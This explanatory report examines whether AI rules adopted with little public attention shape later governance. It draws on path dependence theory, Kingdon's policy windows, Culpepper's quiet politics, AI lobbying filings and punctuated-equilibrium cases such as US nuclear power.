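# How AI rules written with little public attention shape later governance

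## What a quiet-period rule is, and what it means for one to last

Many of the rules that now bear on artificial intelligence (AI) were written when few people outside the affected industries were paying attention. In 1996, for example, the US Congress included a short provision, Section 230, in a large telecommunications act. Section 230 protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. The legal scholar Jeff Kosseff told ProPublica that it passed "with almost no attention whatsoever", and that it took years for people to see what it did. This report examines whether such rules set the course of later governance, and when later governments keep them, rework them or throw them out.

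### Terms

A quiet-period rule is a rule, or a single clause in a larger law, that a government adopts while public attention to it is low. Public attention, which political scientists call salience, is how much voters, news media and elected politicians notice an issue. Section 230 is famous now, but it is still a quiet-period rule because it drew little attention when it was adopted.

Morgan and Ibsen (2021), in *Quiet Politics and the power of business*, argue that no policy area is quiet by nature. They recall that in March 2014, only 13% of British adults put Europe among their top three concerns for the next election. Two years later the country voted to leave the European Union, and the issue dominated British politics for some time. They add that technical subjects are less likely to attract this much attention, and some technical standards hardly ever do. Because attention varies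 by degree, anyone who sorts rules into quiet and noticed has to choose where to draw the line.

A clause can also go unnoticed inside a heavily covered act. Reporters covering the telecommunications act in 1996 wrote about long-distance telephone competition because, Kosseff said, that was where the lobbyists were. In 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the president's closely covered budget bill. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene voted for the bill and said afterwards that she had not known the clause was there, as PolitiFact (2025) reported. By 1 July the clause was notorious, and senators struck it out by 99 votes to 1, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). Counting news stories about the bill would have overstated how much attention the clause had received when the House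 voted.

Path dependence is a process in which early choices make later alternatives harder to adopt or less likely, so the order of events matters. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, traces the term to the idea that a small early advantage or a few random shocks can alter the course of history, and says it is now applied to almost any process in which someone claims to find self-reinforcement. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, separates a broad sense from a narrow one. In the broad sense, earlier events affect later ones somehow, which is true of nearly everything. In the narrow sense, which Pierson takes from the political scientist Margaret Levi, once a country has started down a track, "the costs of reversal are very high". The narrow sense is more useful here because a claim that something is path dependent in that sense can be false.

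Pierson illustrates it with an urn that holds one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. If the first draw is red, the chance of red on the next draw rises from one half to two thirds. Once the urn holds a thousand balls, a single draw shifts the mix by about a tenth of a percentage point at most. The mix settles at a proportion that nobody could have predicted and that depends mostly on the first few draws.

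Lasting is different from path dependence. A rule may stay in force for fifty years because each new legislature happens to like it, in which case its early adoption doesn't explain why it lasted. A rule may also disappear and still have influenced later events, for instance by provoking a backlash.

Writers on AI governance often assume path dependence. Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the Future*, argued from theory that the institutions governments were about to build for AI would constrain or speed up later policy, and would be hard to change once they existed. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, argue mainly from the history of the internet that early choices "can create enduring path dependencies". Neither work measures how often early rules of any kind have locked in.

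### Measuring attention

Political scientists have no agreed way to measure how much an issue matters to the public, according to Good Authority, a site where they write for general readers. They mostly rely on news counts, committee hearings, polls and lobbying filings, each of which has different flaws.

A news count is the number of stories on an issue in some set of newspapers. Anyone can repeat it, for any period the archives cover. Epstein and Segal (2000), in *Measuring Issue Salience*, recommended it for studying people whom researchers cannot poll, such as the justices of the US Supreme Court. It works less well for single clauses, because newspapers usually cover whole acts. A search of old newspapers for a provision's current name may also find nothing because nobody had yet coined the name.

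Researchers use hearings to see which subjects congressional committees took up. In *Studying Policy Dynamics*, Baumgartner, Jones and Wilkerson describe how this method began with issues such as nuclear power, pesticides and smoking and grew into the Policy Agendas Project, a database of political attention. The project's hearings file starts in 1946. Coders give every hearing exactly one topic, so a hearing on a large telecommunications bill is filed under one subject, whatever else the witnesses discussed (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2023, *Congressional Hearings Data Codebook*). The most recent two years may be incomplete, which is a problem for anyone studying AI. Some closed sessions are also missing, possibly 5,000 to 10,000 hearings. A hearing is evidence only that a committee was interested, and for a technical subject that may mean a dozen specialists.

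Polls come closest to asking the public directly. The standard question asks respondents to name the most important problem facing the country. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, shows that the answers combine how much a person cares about an issue (I) with how badly the person thinks things are going on it (P). A respondent names the issue with the highest product, I × P. Suppose someone cares a great deal about defence, 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, but sees little wrong with it, 0.1. Defence scores 0.09 and ranks below an issue that scores 0.4 on both, which has a product of 0.16. Defence can also drop off the list because the economy got worse, even if nobody's view of defence changed.

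AI is an example of how far this can mislead. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem* table for 2026, only 1% of Americans name the advancement of computers and technology. Yet Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* reports that more people than in past years believe AI does more harm than good and expect it to reduce the number of jobs. Nearly every AI rule of 2026 would be a quiet-period rule if we judged attention by the first result, but hardly any would if we judged it by the second.

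Lobbying filings at least list specific issues. Baumgartner and Leech's *Interest Niches and Policy Bandwagons* (2001) uses a random sample of 137 issues from about 19,000 reports that lobbyists filed under a 1995 disclosure law. The median issue involved 15 interest groups, while eight issues involved more than 300 each. The busiest 5% of issues accounted for over 45% of the lobbying and the bottom half for less than 3%. Most issues therefore attract little lobbying, and Baumgartner and Leech note that a group that finds "a quiet policy corner" and asks for a few lines of legislative text may gain a great deal.

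The filings leave out organisations that spent less than $20,500 in six months, as well as media campaigns, lawsuits and comments to agencies. More seriously, they record the attention of organised interests. Businesses, trade associations and professional groups did 85% of the reported spending. A clause with many filings and no news stories is a clear example of quiet politics, which is rulemaking that gets little public attention and in which organised business tends to have the most influence. Filings are therefore most useful alongside a count of news stories.

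### Kinds of rule, and how to undo them

How hard a rule is to undo depends partly on its legal form. To repeal a federal statute, Congress has to pass another one, which requires majorities in both chambers, usually sixty votes in the Senate to end debate, and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. A state legislature can repeal its own statutes, but Congress can also make them unenforceable through preemption, in which a higher level of government bars lower levels from making their own rules on a subject.

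Federal agencies write regulations under powers that Congress gives them. They normally have to publish a proposal, take public comments and give reasons for the final version. Undoing a regulation generally takes the same procedure, according to the *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025) from Harvard's environmental and energy law programme. However, an agency may skip public comment for "good cause", for instance where comment would be impracticable, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules*. Congress can act faster under the Congressional Review Act, which lets it cancel a recent agency rule by a resolution that the Senate can pass with a simple majority. *FAQs on the Congressional Review Act*, from GAO, the audit office of Congress, lists three decisions on California's own vehicle-emission standards that were cancelled on 12 June 2025, including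 one from April 2023.

An executive order is the easiest to undo on paper. A president can amend or revoke an earlier order by issuing a new one, as the political scientist Sharece Thrower notes on the regulation blog Notice & Comment. President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI this way. But being easy to undo doesn't mean that executive orders are often repealed. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff, who studied how long policies stay in force, reports in *How long do policy changes matter?* that a separate study of executive orders found an even lower repeal rate than his own.

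Technical standards are an unusual case. A standard is a specification that an expert body publishes so that different products work together or meet a common test. The body can issue a new version whenever its members agree, but by then manufacturers may have built their products to the old one. Bommasani and colleagues give the internet as an example. Its engineers designed the first protocols for a small community whose members trusted each other. In 1988 a graduate student released a self-copying program that compromised 5–10% of all connected machines within a day. The government prosecuted the student, but the weaknesses remained. No law prevented engineers from fixing them, but a fix would have required changing the machines already in use.

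### What can happen to a rule

Legislators can leave a rule unchanged, amend it or repeal it, courts can reinterpret it, and officials can stop enforcing it. Each of these outcomes raises a question about what it means for a rule to last.

A rule's effects may change while its words stay the same, because the world around it changes. Political scientists call this drift. For example, a law about "publishers" has different effects once software does the publishing.

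An amendment can correct a date or remove nearly all of a rule's substance, so a researcher has to decide how much change ends the original rule. Freitas-Groff counts a policy as in place if it or some version of it is in force. Under a stricter definition, fewer policies would count as lasting. He also notes that proposals Congress rejects often pass later in a weaker form, which makes it even harder to decide whether a policy is in place.

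A rule's text stays the same when judges reinterpret it, when an agency stops enforcing it, or when the agency never had the staff to enforce it. Lack of enforcement is the hardest outcome to detect, because a case that nobody brings leaves no record.

Repeal is an imperfect measure of whether a rule lasted, because legislatures often repeal laws that are already obsolete. When Freitas-Groff excluded such policies from his data, the estimated lasting effect of passing a policy was larger.

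Saying that a rule "lasted" can mean that its wording is still in force or that it still has the effect it had at the start, and either can be true without the other.

### Three difficulties

Scholars mostly study rules that lasted, rather than clauses that were dropped after three years. If nobody noticed such a clause's adoption either, there may be few records to work from. The table below gives invented figures for a hundred rules.

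| | Lasted | Did not last | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet when adopted | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Noticed when adopted | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

In the full table, half of the quiet rules survive, compared with three-quarters of the noticed rules. Someone who collects only the surviving rules sees just the left-hand column, where 40 of the 55 rules were quiet, and could wrongly conclude that quiet adoption helps a rule to last. Quiet rules make up most of the survivors only because many more of them were adopted. Avoiding this error requires starting from a list of everything a legislature adopted in a given period, and such lists are rare for quiet clauses.

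Selection of this kind has misled research on lobbying. Baumgartner and Leech describe one study that took 80 issues from journals of national policy and found conflict between interest groups on every one. Another looked at 402 issues that agricultural groups were working on and found that 92% concerned a single commodity, product or stage of food production. Groups mostly tried to avoid conflict on these narrow issues. Because the two studies chose issues differently, they give opposite impressions of how often lobbyists oppose each other.

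Quiet rules may also last because they are minor. If a rule affects few people and costs little, nobody bothers to repeal it, and its survival is not evidence of path dependence. Freitas-Groff tested this on state referendums. He rated each policy's impact on a five-point scale and looked up official forecasts of its cost, and neither predicted how long the policy stayed in place. However, policies that directly affected more people were less likely to last, as were those that had drawn more news coverage beforehand. Path dependence and minor importance therefore both remain possible explanations, since a rule that affects few people is minor in that sense. All his policies had also reached a ballot, so none was as obscure as a clause deep inside a budget bill.

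Finally, the same rule might have been adopted later anyway. Freitas-Groff compared referendums that barely passed with referendums that barely failed, reasoning that a percentage point or two of the vote is close to luck. A century later, just under 80% of the policies that barely passed were in force, as were just under 40% of those that barely failed, which voters or legislators had since adopted. Looking only at the first group would therefore make the original vote's effect seem about twice as large as it was.

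A quiet clause can seldom be compared with a nearly identical one that failed to pass. The nearest substitute is a neighbouring state or country that never adopted the clause, but neighbours copy each other's rules, which weakens the comparison.

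## How rules get written when few people are watching

A rule written with little public attention still needs someone to draft it and legislators or officials who are ready to adopt it. The best-known account of how these come together is by the American political scientist John Kingdon. He developed it from federal health and transport policy in the 1970s and 1980s, according to the textbook chapter *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*, and published it in 1984. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, who work on the theory today, describe it as a way to explain policymaking when people can think about the same problem in more than one way.

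### Policy windows

Kingdon pictured policymaking as three streams that run mostly independently of each other.

In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as a problem the government should deal with, sometimes after it has existed for years. Their view may shift because of a focusing event such as a fatal crash, an indicator such as a rising crash count, or complaints about an existing programme.

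In the policy stream, specialists unknown to most voters work on solutions. They propose ideas, revise them and drop the ones that look unworkable, too expensive or unacceptable to whoever would have to approve them. Some proposals survive this process long before anyone outside the group wants them.

The political stream consists of the national mood, pressure from interest groups and who holds office. An election can change it overnight while the problem and the available solutions stay the same.

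A policy window opens when a pressing problem appears or when politics shifts, for example when a new administration takes over. Somebody then has to join the streams. Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs and defined them as "advocates for proposals or for the prominence of ideas", a definition that *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*, by Petridou, Sparf and colleagues, still uses. They spend time, money and reputation on a proposal, keep it ready, and present it as the answer to whatever problem has just caught politicians' attention, so the solution often comes before the problem. Windows tend to be short and hard to predict, and they close when attention moves elsewhere or receptive politicians leave office.

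Rules can be written without public attention. A problem may worry only a few officials, and the national mood hardly matters if voters have no view on the issue. Even when an issue becomes prominent, legislators mostly choose among proposals that specialists prepared earlier. A sponsor can also use an opportunity to legislate that arose for another reason, as House Republicans did when they put the moratorium on state AI laws into the budget bill.

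Kingdon's theory is easier to apply than to test, because once a law has passed, anyone can look back and find a problem, a proposal and a favourable mood. Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, complains that most scholars use the theory superficially, without explaining its metaphor or connecting its concepts to their results.

### Ethics in federal AI documents

Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, made the theory more testable by setting out competing predictions about US federal AI policy. If agencies followed what he calls the traditional approach to technology policy, their documents would emphasize economic growth and international competition and rely on experts. If they followed a newer "transformative" approach, the documents would put social goals first and give the public a real role.

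He took the AI documents that the federal government listed on its AI website for 2016 to 2020. After removing one duplicate and two that barely mentioned AI, he had 63, including strategies, reports, budget papers and requests for information. He read about 2,300 pages and labelled more than 4,100 paragraphs by the problems, solutions, events and arguments in them. He weighted the results so that long documents wouldn't count more than short ones.

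Ethics came up almost everywhere, but it was seldom the main concern.

| Way of framing AI | Documents that include it | Documents where it is the most common |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | 59 | 40 |
| Ethics | 57 | 12 |
| Geopolitics | 37 | 4 |

No single frame led in the remaining seven documents. Nearly 96% of the focusing events agencies cited were traditional, such as technical advances or military developments. They hardly mentioned widely reported scandals over biased facial recognition and wrongful arrests. The most common solutions were cooperation (mostly between government and industry), research funding, access to data and workforce training, which together made up 53% of the total.

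Schiff therefore calls the ethics advocates' success partial. They got their subject into introductions and mission statements, but agencies said less about it when they described what they would do. Agencies also often treated ethics as a means to other goals, such as earning public trust so that more people would adopt AI.

Two of Schiff's explanations come from the tests that Kingdon thought a proposal must pass. One is technical feasibility. Engineers can write a privacy standard, but nobody had a comparable tool for inequality. The other is whether a proposal fits the values of the people who must approve it. Many agencies called for retraining workers, but almost none proposed a stronger safety net or redistributive taxes. Schiff also points to the limits of agencies' authority, since a road-safety agency can regulate the safety of self-driving cars but not social inequality.

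He did all the labelling himself, so his judgments can't be compared with a second reader's. The documents come almost entirely from the executive branch and stop in 2020. He acknowledges that scandals may have influenced legislators without showing up in agency reports. He also measured only the agenda, and an agency that never mentions inequality may still face a law on it later. The study is better evidence of which proposals were already available when public interest in AI grew.

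### Quiet politics

Kingdon's theory leaves open who tends to win when voters aren't paying attention. Culpepper (2011) argues in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* that business usually does, and that its power falls as public attention rises.

Culpepper's evidence is mainly about hostile takeovers, in which a buyer gains control of a company against its managers' wishes. Takeovers can lead to layoffs, yet voters rarely take an interest in takeover rules. He compared France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, whose rules ranged from permissive to restrictive. Neither the party in government nor alliances between interest groups explained the differences. In all four countries, managers of large firms got the rules they preferred, often over considerable political opposition. French and German rules differed because managers in the two countries wanted different things.

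Managers knew how companies worked, and legislators and reporters who didn't know tended to defer to them. Managers also sat on the informal working groups that wrote the rules. *Quiet politics*, a review of the book, describes one such group, the Peters Committee, which drew up a voluntary code of corporate governance in the Netherlands in 1997. A former chief executive chaired it. Its members came from the pension funds, the Amsterdam Stock Exchange and an association of companies that issue shares and bonds. The unions had no seat. Dutch companies essentially ignored the code's forty recommendations. Finance scholars call the code a failure of self-regulation, but Culpepper points out that managers kept their takeover defences, which was what they most wanted. He thinks this kind of access matters more than campaign donations.

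Business does worse on issues voters care about. After the airline Swissair collapsed in 2001, the Swiss public learned how much managers had earned even in failing companies. Campaigners launched a popular initiative against "fat-cat salaries", and 67.9% of voters backed it in 2013 despite business opposition, as Morgan and Ibsen recount. In the United States, the political scientist Mark Smith examined over two thousand issues on which the Chamber of Commerce, the largest business lobby, had taken a position. He found that it tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side, according to American Affairs. That sample leans towards prominent issues, though, because issues that unite American business are often ones voters notice.

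Culpepper used interviews and traced decisions step by step, rather than just inferring what managers wanted from what they got. Still, the core of the book covers one policy area in four rich countries, mostly in the mid-2000s.

Morgan and Ibsen's main objection to Culpepper is that no policy area is quiet by nature, so people can create attention. Those who lose from a quiet deal have a reason to publicise it. In Denmark, employers and leading unions tried to settle labour-market questions privately, but rival unionists and the media drew attention to who would lose, and union members voted some of the deals down. Politicians can also publicise one subject while keeping another quiet. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán campaigned on immigration and national culture while his government kept its arrangements with foreign carmakers out of public debate.

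Business sometimes gains from publicity too. German banks campaigned publicly against EU rules on how much capital they must hold, a technical subject, arguing that the rules would cut off credit to small firms. The campaign persuaded the EU to loosen the requirements, which is hard to reconcile with Culpepper's theory. Another problem for the theory is that firms work to keep some issues quiet. Low attention is then partly a result of business power and can't be treated as a separate cause of it.

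Culpepper (2021) accepts in his reply, *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, that attention often depends on political context. But he maintains that voters in most places care about certain subjects, such as income tax, immigration and trade, even if their interest rises and falls. Morgan and Ibsen agree that technical subjects are less likely to become noisy, so the two sides mainly differ over how far campaigners can change how much attention an issue gets. AI policy has subjects of both types. Almost any voter can take an interest in the effect of AI on jobs, but probably not in the wording of a testing standard.

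### A race between regulators and a growing industry

The companies Culpepper studied were established, and everyone knew roughly what a takeover was. Regulators of a new technology also have to find out what harm it does. Callander (2025) describes this as a race in *Regulating AI*, a short chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER).

Policymakers don't know the best rule for AI from the start, so they can't impose it while the industry is still weak. Laboratory tests reveal only some of the technology's effects. Policymakers learn mostly by watching people use it, so the industry has to grow before they can learn much. As it grows, it also becomes an interest group. By the time policymakers know which rule they want, the industry may be strong enough to block it.

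Market size doesn't translate directly into political strength. Callander lists four things that help an industry deliver votes to politicians:

- the number of people who work in it or supply it
- how sympathetic the public is
- how much money it has
- whether its voters live where they affect elections

The first firms to enter a market are also the first to start acquiring these things, which makes them first in politics too. Google, for example, lobbied Nevada for the first state law on self-driving cars. Early firms can use their influence against competitors as well as regulators, by asking for standards that suit their own technology. New companies that expect this have a reason to copy the established approach, because a rule against it would also hurt the early firms. The industry may end up using whichever method came first without properly trying the others, which is path dependence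 in the technology itself. When firms settle on a method because they have become good at it, the practice has at least some value, but Callander sees no such benefit when lobbying is the cause.

He suggests giving a chosen agency authority over AI early, which would make it harder for the industry to put pressure on legislators, but he warns that the industry may then capture the agency. He also suggests structuring the industry so that the firms with the most money are separate from those with many workers and a popular message.

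The chapter contains no data. Its one example of an industry winning influence this way is cryptocurrency, whose firms became the largest political contributors in the 2024 US elections. Callander expects an industry to get its way more often as it grows, while Culpepper expects it to do so less often if the public starts paying attention. These predictions conflict for AI, because the industry has grown and the public has started paying attention. The Senate rejected the moratorium on state laws that parts of the industry had wanted, which fits Culpepper better, but it is a single vote.

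### What lobbying filings reveal

Organisations that lobby the US federal government must file quarterly reports. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), published by the advocacy group Public Citizen, is the most detailed recent count of AI lobbyists. It counts those whose House filings from 2020 to 2025 mentioned AI, autonomous vehicles or data centres. Their number stayed near 1,300 a year until 2022, then rose to 2,210 in 2023 and 3,570 in 2025, when they made up about a quarter of all federal lobbyists.

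OpenAI and Anthropic, which now lobby heavily, barely had a presence in Washington a few years ago, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). They and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). The rise is what Callander would predict, although it may also be a response to the bills and public criticism of the same years.

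Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82% of AI lobbying in 2025, counting each lobbyist once per client. That is close to the share Baumgartner and Leech found for business and professional groups across all lobbying in the 1990s. The measures differ, but AI lobbying doesn't look unusually one-sided by Washington standards.

It is much harder to learn from the filings what lobbyists asked for. *Feeling the Elephant*, by the newsletter writer cainhillier, looks at a report from late 2024 on $60,000 that Microsoft paid to a lobbying firm. A single entry covered AI, cloud computing, supply chains, Section 230, privacy and government surveillance. The entry doesn't show which of these mattered most or which members of Congress the lobbyists spoke to. Organisations report one rounded sum for the quarter, as ProPublica explains on its page of filings, so Meta's $5.9 million covers everything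 it lobbied on. Any total for AI, such as the record $130 million for 2025 in Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026), depends on which spending the person counting attributes to AI.

Word searches miss some relevant lobbying and return some that is irrelevant. Nvidia's lobbyists described one subject as "international trade in the semiconductor industry", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI lobbying soars in Washington among big firms and upstarts*. A search for "artificial intelligence" would miss that phrase, even though Nvidia's trade dispute was about selling AI chips to China. When cainhillier searched for lobbying on the preemption of state AI laws, nearly all the results before mid-2025 were about financial institutions.

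Filings also rarely show which side a lobbyist took. One entry on ProPublica's page reads "mitigating catastrophic risks from advanced, general-purpose artificial intelligence". Either a safety campaigner or a company hoping to weaken a safety bill could have written that. POGO notes that some AI companies favour more oversight. Federal filings also don't cover lobbying in state capitals, where legislators passed many of the early rules on AI.

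### Quiet rules and captured rules

The fact that a rule passed quietly doesn't show that industry wrote it for its own benefit. Birhane, Angius and colleagues argue in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* that capture of AI regulation, in which companies steer it to their own advantage at the public's expense, is extensive enough to be an emergency. They identified 27 ways it can happen and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. However, they say they did not try to measure the extent of capture, and their sample of news stories leaves out any deal that reporters missed.

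Plenty of people besides company lobbyists work on policy in quiet periods. Mukherjee and Howlett (2015), in *Who Is a Stream?*, sort the people in Kingdon's streams into expert communities that define problems, specialists who promote a particular policy tool, and coalitions of advocates who fight political battles. These groups may include people from industry but don't have to. The ethics advocates in Schiff's study got their subject into 57 of 63 federal documents, most of which were written before the surge in AI lobbying. Military and intelligence agencies were among the most active on ethics, and the Air Force warned that AI "is not the solution to every problem".

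In Denmark, quiet bargaining favoured whoever took part, including some unions. Export manufacturers and their unions settled wages together, while unions in construction and the public sector had to accept terms they hadn't negotiated. Culpepper notes that committees of experts favour business unless firms disagree among themselves, and AI companies often do.

Showing that a particular rule was captured requires knowing what the companies wanted beforehand, who drafted the text, and whether it gave them something other groups opposed. The Peters Committee case comes close to meeting this test because Culpepper documented the committee's membership and the managers' priorities. Lobbying totals don't come close, because they show only that companies tried to influence the rules.

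Rules can leave the public out even when no company has captured them. Schiff found that when agencies proposed involving experts from government and industry, they often named the roles, institutions and timelines. The agencies mentioned the public in 46 documents, but called for public engagement in only 24 and referred to public opinion in 13.

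## Why an early rule might last, and why it might be overturned

A rule written with little public attention has few supporters at first, because few people know about it. Political scientists have several explanations of how such a rule can still last for decades, and a theory of why settled arrangements sometimes collapse within a few years.

### Rules that get harder to reverse

Pierson takes his explanation from economics. A process has increasing returns when each step in one direction makes the next step in that direction more attractive than the alternatives. The economist Brian Arthur identified four features that give technologies increasing returns, and Douglass North argued that institutions have these features too.

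If a state requires companies to have their hiring software audited for bias every year, companies and auditors pay to hire staff and build test systems. They would have to pay these set-up costs again under a different rule. They also learn, so the fifth audit takes less time than the first, while any alternative is still untried. Coordination strengthens the rule further when neighbouring states copy its definition of an audit and software makers design products to produce the records it requires. Arthur's fourth feature is adaptive expectations, meaning that people act on their guesses about which option will win. A software maker that expects the audit rule to spread will build for it, which helps it spread.

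A rule can also last because the groups that benefit from it defend it politically. The auditors now earn their living from the law, but organising them is hard at first, since an auditor who pays no dues benefits from it as much as one who does. Once an association exists, though, it tends to last, and it can lobby against repeal. Pierson cites the political scientist Theda Skocpol, who counted the US voluntary associations that had ever enrolled more than 1% of the population, or half that for single-sex groups. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that level for at least fifty years. These were some of the most successful associations in American history, so ordinary trade groups probably don't last as long.

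Ideas can persist too. Pierson argues that politics is so complicated that people fit new information into the picture they already have. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines how such a picture may be forming for AI, using six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The 21 witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and Leach argues that they used the hearings to make some kinds of regulation seem unworkable or even un-American. The study doesn't follow the senators afterwards, so it can't show whether these ideas lasted.

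Politics mostly lacks the means that markets have to correct bad choices. A badly run company loses customers to its competitors, but a government agency seldom has competitors. Politicians also have little reason to take political risks for a change whose benefits will arrive after they have left office. In 1981, when an adviser asked David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, to deal with Social Security's long-term finances, Stockman said he didn't want to waste "a lot of political capital on some other guy's problem" in 2010.

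The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that increasing returns matter much. They argue that a bad path is interesting only if people could have avoided it with the information they had at the time, and they think such cases are rare because investors profit from spotting the better option early. Pierson replies that an unavoidable mistake can still explain why a society ended up where it did. He adds that nobody can patent a better institution or raise venture capital to build one.

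This answers the point about investors well, but it doesn't show how often rules become locked in. Pierson accepts that not all of politics works this way and that governments can sometimes force a switch, as when Britain moved to the metric system by law. He thinks this was possible because the costs were fairly low and the main difficulty was getting everyone to change at once. By the same reasoning, an AI rule that only requires a yearly form should be much easier to replace than one that companies have built their products around.

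### What the first draw does

Pierson's urn starts with one red ball and one black, and each drawn ball goes back with another of its colour. Here red stands for one type of rule and black for its rival. If the first draw is red, red's share rises to 2/3. The next draw raises that share to 3/4 with probability 2/3 or lowers it to 1/2 with probability 1/3, so the expected share is still (2/3 × 3/4) + (1/3 × 1/2) = 2/3. Later draws don't change the expected share either, so red's expected final share is 2/3.

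If the first ball drawn is red, red has a 3/4 chance of ending with a majority. Before anyone draws, every final share from 0 to 1 is equally likely, so red ends with a majority in half of all runs. In those runs its final share averages 3/4, halfway between 1/2 and 1. Every order of the same draws is equally likely, so the first ball is red in 3/4 of those runs. This means 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 of all runs start with red and end with a red majority. Half of all runs start with red, so three quarters of those end with a red majority.

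If each ball is instead returned without an extra ball, the draws are independent and the first one's effect on the totals fades. If the first of 101 such draws is red, red's expected share is 50.5% and its chance of a majority is 54%. Both figures approach 50% with more draws.

Even in Pierson's urn, black ends up in the majority in a quarter of the runs where red is drawn first. The urn also leaves out repeal, because nobody can empty it and start again. Its final mix of colors can take any value, whereas Pierson suspects that many real processes have only two likely outcomes.

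### Lasting without growing support

A rule can also last without gaining any supporters. Veto points, the stages at which somebody can block a change, protect whatever is already in force. If 58 of the 100 US senators come to dislike a clause, the other 42 can still block its repeal by ordinary legislation, because ending debate takes 60 votes. If the president vetoes a repeal, 34 senators are enough to sustain the veto. The same hurdles would stop many clauses from passing on their own, which is one reason sponsors put them into large bills that Congress has to pass.

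Lawmakers sometimes add hurdles on purpose. Pierson cites the political scientist Terry Moe, who argues that politicians expect their rivals to take over eventually, so they design agencies that later governments can't easily control, even though this limits their own control too.

Fading interest can also protect a rule. Its supporters move on once they have it, and those who might object have never heard of it. A legislature can deal with only a few matters at a time, so it rarely returns to a rule that nobody complains about. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) points out that governments may continue a policy long after the problem that justified it has eased.

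Neither veto points nor fading interest makes a rule harder to repeal as it ages. Opponents can remove a rule protected by veto points once they win enough seats, and the first attempt to repeal a forgotten rule may succeed.

### Drift and layering

A rule can also lose much of its effect through drift. The US federal minimum wage, a common example, reached $7.25 an hour in 2009 and stayed there for the next fifteen years, while inflation cut its buying power by about 30%. Drift can be deliberate, since politicians who would lose a vote to cut the minimum wage can achieve much the same by blocking increases.

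In layering, legislators add new rules to an old one without removing it. Since the 1970s, Congress has created several kinds of tax-favoured retirement account alongside Social Security, the public pension. Social Security remains, but people who can afford to save have less reason to depend on it. In the hiring example, the state might keep its audit requirement and exempt any company that follows a voluntary industry standard. If nearly every company took the exemption, the requirement would still be law, but few companies would have to do an audit.

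Veto points encourage both drift and layering, because blocking an update or adding an exemption usually takes fewer votes than repeal.

### How settled arrangements break

In their theory of punctuated equilibrium, the American political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argue that policy stays much the same for long periods and then changes a great deal in short bursts when attention shifts.

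An early rule might last because governments, like people, can concentrate on only a few things at once (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006, *Essays on Policy Dynamics*). They leave most issues to policy subsystems, each made up of the agencies, legislators, firms and experts who routinely handle one area. Baumgartner and Jones call a subsystem dominated by a single interest a policy monopoly. It has an institution in charge and a policy image, which is a simple, widely accepted idea of what the policy is for. For example, an industry might present itself as a source of economic progress. While outsiders accept that image, they have little reason to interfere, and insiders deal with complaints by making small adjustments.

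The monopoly is at risk when a different image of the issue takes hold. People who had stayed out of it feel entitled to a say and can take the issue to a different venue, such as a court, a state government or another congressional committee. Success in one venue encourages people in others. Baumgartner and Jones, in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, give the example of tobacco. Mississippi's attorney general promoted new legal arguments against the cigarette companies, others copied them, and the industry eventually agreed to a settlement costing hundreds of billions of dollars. The public then loses interest, but any new institutions stay in place and a new period of stability begins.

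Baumgartner and Jones call the burst of changes positive feedback because each change strengthens the attack on the existing rule and makes the next change more likely. Pierson uses the same term for the process that strengthens a rule and keeps it in place.

Moving to a bigger venue doesn't always help the side that moves. In Europe, immigrants' rights groups won cases in national courts, but their opponents took the issue to the European Union and weakened those victories.

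### Nuclear power

*The Politics of Disequilibrium* (Baumgartner and Jones, 1991) uses civilian nuclear power in the United States as its main example of a policy monopoly. After the Second World War, Congress gave its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy exclusive control of all nuclear bills, civilian and military. The committee worked closely with the Atomic Energy Commission, an agency that both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and they made many decisions in private. Baumgartner and Jones recall that Americans in 1955 expected nuclear electricity to be "too cheap to meter", but two decades and billions of dollars later thought it dangerous.

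Opponents made progress by going outside the monopoly. Local groups challenged plant licences, and in 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the commission had not properly considered environmental harm when it licensed plants. In 1974 Congress voted to abolish the commission and hand its safety work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Congress then moved most of the joint committee's civilian work to other committees, and abolished the joint committee in August 1977. All of this happened before the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant.

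Even without the change in attitudes, power companies had reasons to stop ordering nuclear reactors, because plants became more expensive to build in the 1970s and demand for electricity grew more slowly.

Some of the monopoly's rules also survived the burst that destroyed its institutions. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, named after two members of the joint committee, which limits how much nuclear operators have to pay after an accident. Congress meant it to last ten years but has kept renewing it, most recently in 2024. Power companies had built plants on the assumption that the limit would continue, which fits Pierson's account.

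Baumgartner and Jones studied eight issues, including pesticides and smoking, to show how powerful industries can lose. Cases chosen for that purpose can't show how often such industries lose.
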